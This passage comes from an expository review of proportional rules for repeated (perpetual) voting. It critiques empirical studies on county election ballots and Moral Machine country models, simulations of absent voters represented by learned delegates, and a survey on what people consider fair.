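Sequential Phragmén matches PAV at the 25th percentile in Shasta County, slightly exceeds it in Colorado, and has a lower Gini coefficient in both. Its average utility is 0.03 lower, or about one contest per voter. An offline rule can lose less utility by giving minorities the contests that the majority wins only narrowly. An online rule has to decide each contest before the later ones are known, even if giving a minority one of those instead would lose less utility.

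Guarantees for individual voters are very weak with so many voters and so few rounds. A group in a typical Shasta series needs about 53 members to be entitled to a single win. Under serial dictatorship, only 32 of the 1,682 voters would ever get a turn. The rule still reaches an average of 0.50 and a 25th percentile of 0.33, because most voters agree fairly often with whoever decides.

The ballots are a rough fit for the model. Voters could usually choose just one candidate per contest, and the study coun ts this as approval of that candidate only. If a voter would have been happy with two of the candidates, her satisfaction therefore isn't counted when her second choice wins, which makes compromises look worse than they are. Where several seats on a board were open, voters could choose several candidates, and Chandak and colleagues treated these votes as approvals in a contest for one seat.

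Single-choice ballots also make the weak PJR and weak EJR guarantees equivalent, so data like these can hardly show the theoretical advantage of Equal Shares over Sequential Phragmén.

The model also assumes that contests are independent and equally important. But a voter may want a new tax only if a particular spending measure passes, or support one party for the council because she expects the other to win the mayor's office. The model also gives a race for governor the same weight as one for a local board, so a minority might get its full share of contests and still lose every one that matters to it. Chandak and colleagues suggest weights and links between issues as extensions, but their experiments use neither.

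Finally, the results cover only series with at most 10,000 voters, because the exact PAV calculation took too long for larger ones. The local search described earlier might have handled those.

### Country models and the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online survey about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars. Respondents see two outcomes that injure different people and choose the one they prefer. Chandak and colleagues used its data to study virtual democracy, in which models of people's preferences vote in their place. The researchers wanted to test the aggregation method and do not consider car ethics a promising application.

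Respondents answered only 13 comparisons each, too few to train accurate individual models, so the study trained one model for each of 197 countries and gave each country one vote. As a baseline, it trained one model on 100 answers from each country and used only that model to make decisions.

Each series had 100 rounds, and each setting had 1,000 trials. The alternatives came either at random from a pool of 240,000 or from the 500 that the country models ranked most differently. The table shows the setting with 100 alternatives per round, where each country approves only its favourite.

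| Alternatives | Measure | Combined model | Approval voting | Sequential Phragmén | Equal Shares | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| | Gini | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| High disagreement | Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
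| | Gini | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random alternatives, the countries agree so often that the rule hardly matters. When disagreement is high, the online rule again does almost as well as the offline one. In all four settings that Chandak and colleagues tried, Sequential Phragmén and PAV differ by at most 0.01 in both average and 25th-percentile utility.

The gain from proportional rules is much smaller here than in the simulations. Chandak and colleagues describe the proportional rules' Gini coefficients as much smaller than those of approval voting and the combined model, but the reported means differ by at most 0.02. In the four high-disagreement settings, the average country wins five to eight fewer rounds out of 100 under PAV than under approval voting, while the 25th percentile rises by only one to three rounds. Someone who values every win equally would prefer approval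 voting in these settings.

In the setting shown in the table, the combined model makes the same decision as approval voting in 87% of high-disagreement rounds, compared with 76% for PAV and 61% for Perpetual Consensus. Chandak and colleagues conclude that the combined model favours majority and plurality opinions, so training on the same number of answers from every country evidently does not give every country a proportional say.

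The same problem may exist within each country, where a single model represents many people's answers and may reflect those of the majority. The study's measures cannot detect this because they compare decisions with the approvals the models predict, and no respondent judged the results.

### Voters who miss rounds

All of these experiments use complete ballots, although many groups rarely have everyone present. Shah and colleagues simulated 100 series of 50 rounds with 14 majority voters and 6 minority voters, some of whom miss rounds at random. Each alternative has five features, such as cost or feasibility. Apart from some random noise, a voter approves an alternative if its features, weighted by her priorities, score above a threshold.

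If an absence counts as an empty ballot, an absent voter gains influence in much the same way as a free-rider. Absences lengthened dry spells and made influence less equal under Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. Under Sequential Phragmén, dry spells also became longer, but influence became slightly more equal. It was usually still much less equal than under the other two rules. Approval voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when many majority voters were absent.

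Shah and colleagues then gave each voter an artificial delegate, a statistical model that estimates her priorities and threshold from her past ballots and votes on her behalf only when she is absent. With delegates, dry spells and inequality stayed close to their levels under full turnout, although slightly fewer voters met their quotas under Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus. The benefit lasted until voters missed more than half of the rounds. At very high rates of absence, the delegates had too few ballots to learn from.

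This is an easy test for the delegates, because they are based on the same kind of weighted score that the simulation uses to generate the ballots. Real preferences may not follow such a formula, and Shah and colleagues note that preferences can also change over time. The simulation also made absence equally likely in both groups. If night-shift workers miss most evening meetings and share many views, their absence would hurt them more than random absence does, and their delegates would have the least data.

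In the simulations, dry spells were longest and influence was most unequal when the two groups were distinct but their members still disagreed among themselves. Fairness is easier to achieve when each group votes almost as one, because a rule can alternate between the groups, or when there are no clear groups, because no majority dominates. Small minorities had especially long dry spells, even when influence was no more unequal overall, because a small group is entitled to only a few wins.

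### What people consider fair

*Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting*, by Bulteau and co-authors, reports a survey that asked 190 people which outcomes they found desirable in simple series of decisions. About half had a view of fairness that matched some part of the paper's framework, which consists of several versions of JR and PJR.

This gives the guarantees some support outside the theory, but the half who agreed with the framework did not all have the same version in mind, and the other half had different views. The participants were also judging simple examples, and people who have just lost ten votes in a row might care more about when they next win than about their group's share of the total.
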